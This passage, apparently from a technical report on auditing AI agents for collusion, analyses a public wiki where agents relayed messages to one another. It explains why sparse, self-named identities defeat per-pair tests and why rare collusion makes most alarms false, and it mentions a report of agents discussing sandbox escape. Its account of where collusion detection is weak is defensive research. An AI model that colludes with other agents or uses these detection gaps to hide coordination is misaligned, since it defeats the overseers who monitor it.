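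The corrected test kept all pairs, but left out agents with fewer than five edits and a few general pages that almost every visitor edited. In 88.6% of the 27,162 pairs, the two edits were by different agents, a significantly lower share than shuffling the agents' names would give. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page. Murtuza cautions that the test could miss moderate coordination. With 606 agents, two randomly chosen edits are nearly always by different agents, so coordination can hardly make that more common.

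The content of the edits clearly showed that the agents were communicating, although the timing did not. Of the 13,692 revisions in the full analysis, 4,320 (31.6%) contained language that the agents used to pass on messages, such as "relay" or references to a particular round of the test. An earlier search for ordinary words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33.

### Too many names, too few observations

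The public data contain 14,591 revisions under 3,103 identities, an average of 4.7 each, which is too few to learn much about any one identity. Suppose an auditor estimates how often each identity relays messages, starting from a prior with a mean of 31.6% and a total pseudo-count of 20. After five edits, the estimate would be 45% if all five relayed messages and 25% if none did, so even an identity that only relayed messages would look fairly similar to the rest.

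Pairs are a bigger problem. There are about 4.8 million possible pairs of identities, but outside the general pages, fewer than 60,000 pairs of edits came from different agents on the same page within a day. At least 98% of the pairs of identities therefore have no joint record of this kind.

The identities are also unreliable, because the agents chose their own names. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 distinct names. One agent could have used several names, splitting its record, or several agents could have shared a name, merging theirs. An auditor could pool the counts, as in the earlier method for copies of one model, to learn how the agents behaved as a group, but this would not show which of them were coordinating.

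### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. A platform with 142 agents has about 10,000 pairs to check. Suppose 10 of those pairs collude, and a test catches 90% of colluding pairs with a 1% false-alarm rate. It flags 9 colluding pairs and about 100 innocent ones, so about 8% of the flagged pairs are colluding.

The next table shows how this changes with the quality of the test. The second and third rows use the detection rates of the best free-choice probe and the classifier of public positions, as if those rates applied to pairs.

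| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Colluding pairs flagged | Innocent pairs flagged | Chance that a flagged pair colludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 45% | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.5 | 100 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate matters far more here than catching the last few colluders. This can be easy to miss in benchmarks because collusion is common in them. In Mohsin and Rahman's main committee data, about a third of the meetings involved an attempt to collude. If a test detected 90% of those attempts and raised false alarms in 1% of the other meetings, about 98% of its alarms would be correct.

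The false-alarm rate may also rise in a new setting. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe from one task to the other without adjusting its threshold, the rate rose from 1% to 2.5% in one direction and to 4% in the other. At 4%, the platform would flag about 400 innocent pairs.

An auditor using a Bayes factor can account for the rarity of collusion directly. The prior odds are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999, so the auditor needs a factor of about 1,000 to reach even odds and about 19,000 to be 95% sure. The earlier record of ten votes has a factor of about 8,000, which would make the pair about 89% likely to be colluding.

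The platform could also give flagged pairs a second test. If that test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, about 8 colluding pairs and 1 innocent pair would fail both. But innocent pairs that failed the first test because they use the same language model, or respond to the same costs, would probably also fail a similar test. The second test should therefore use different evidence, such as the agents' private messages or their response to a forced price cut.
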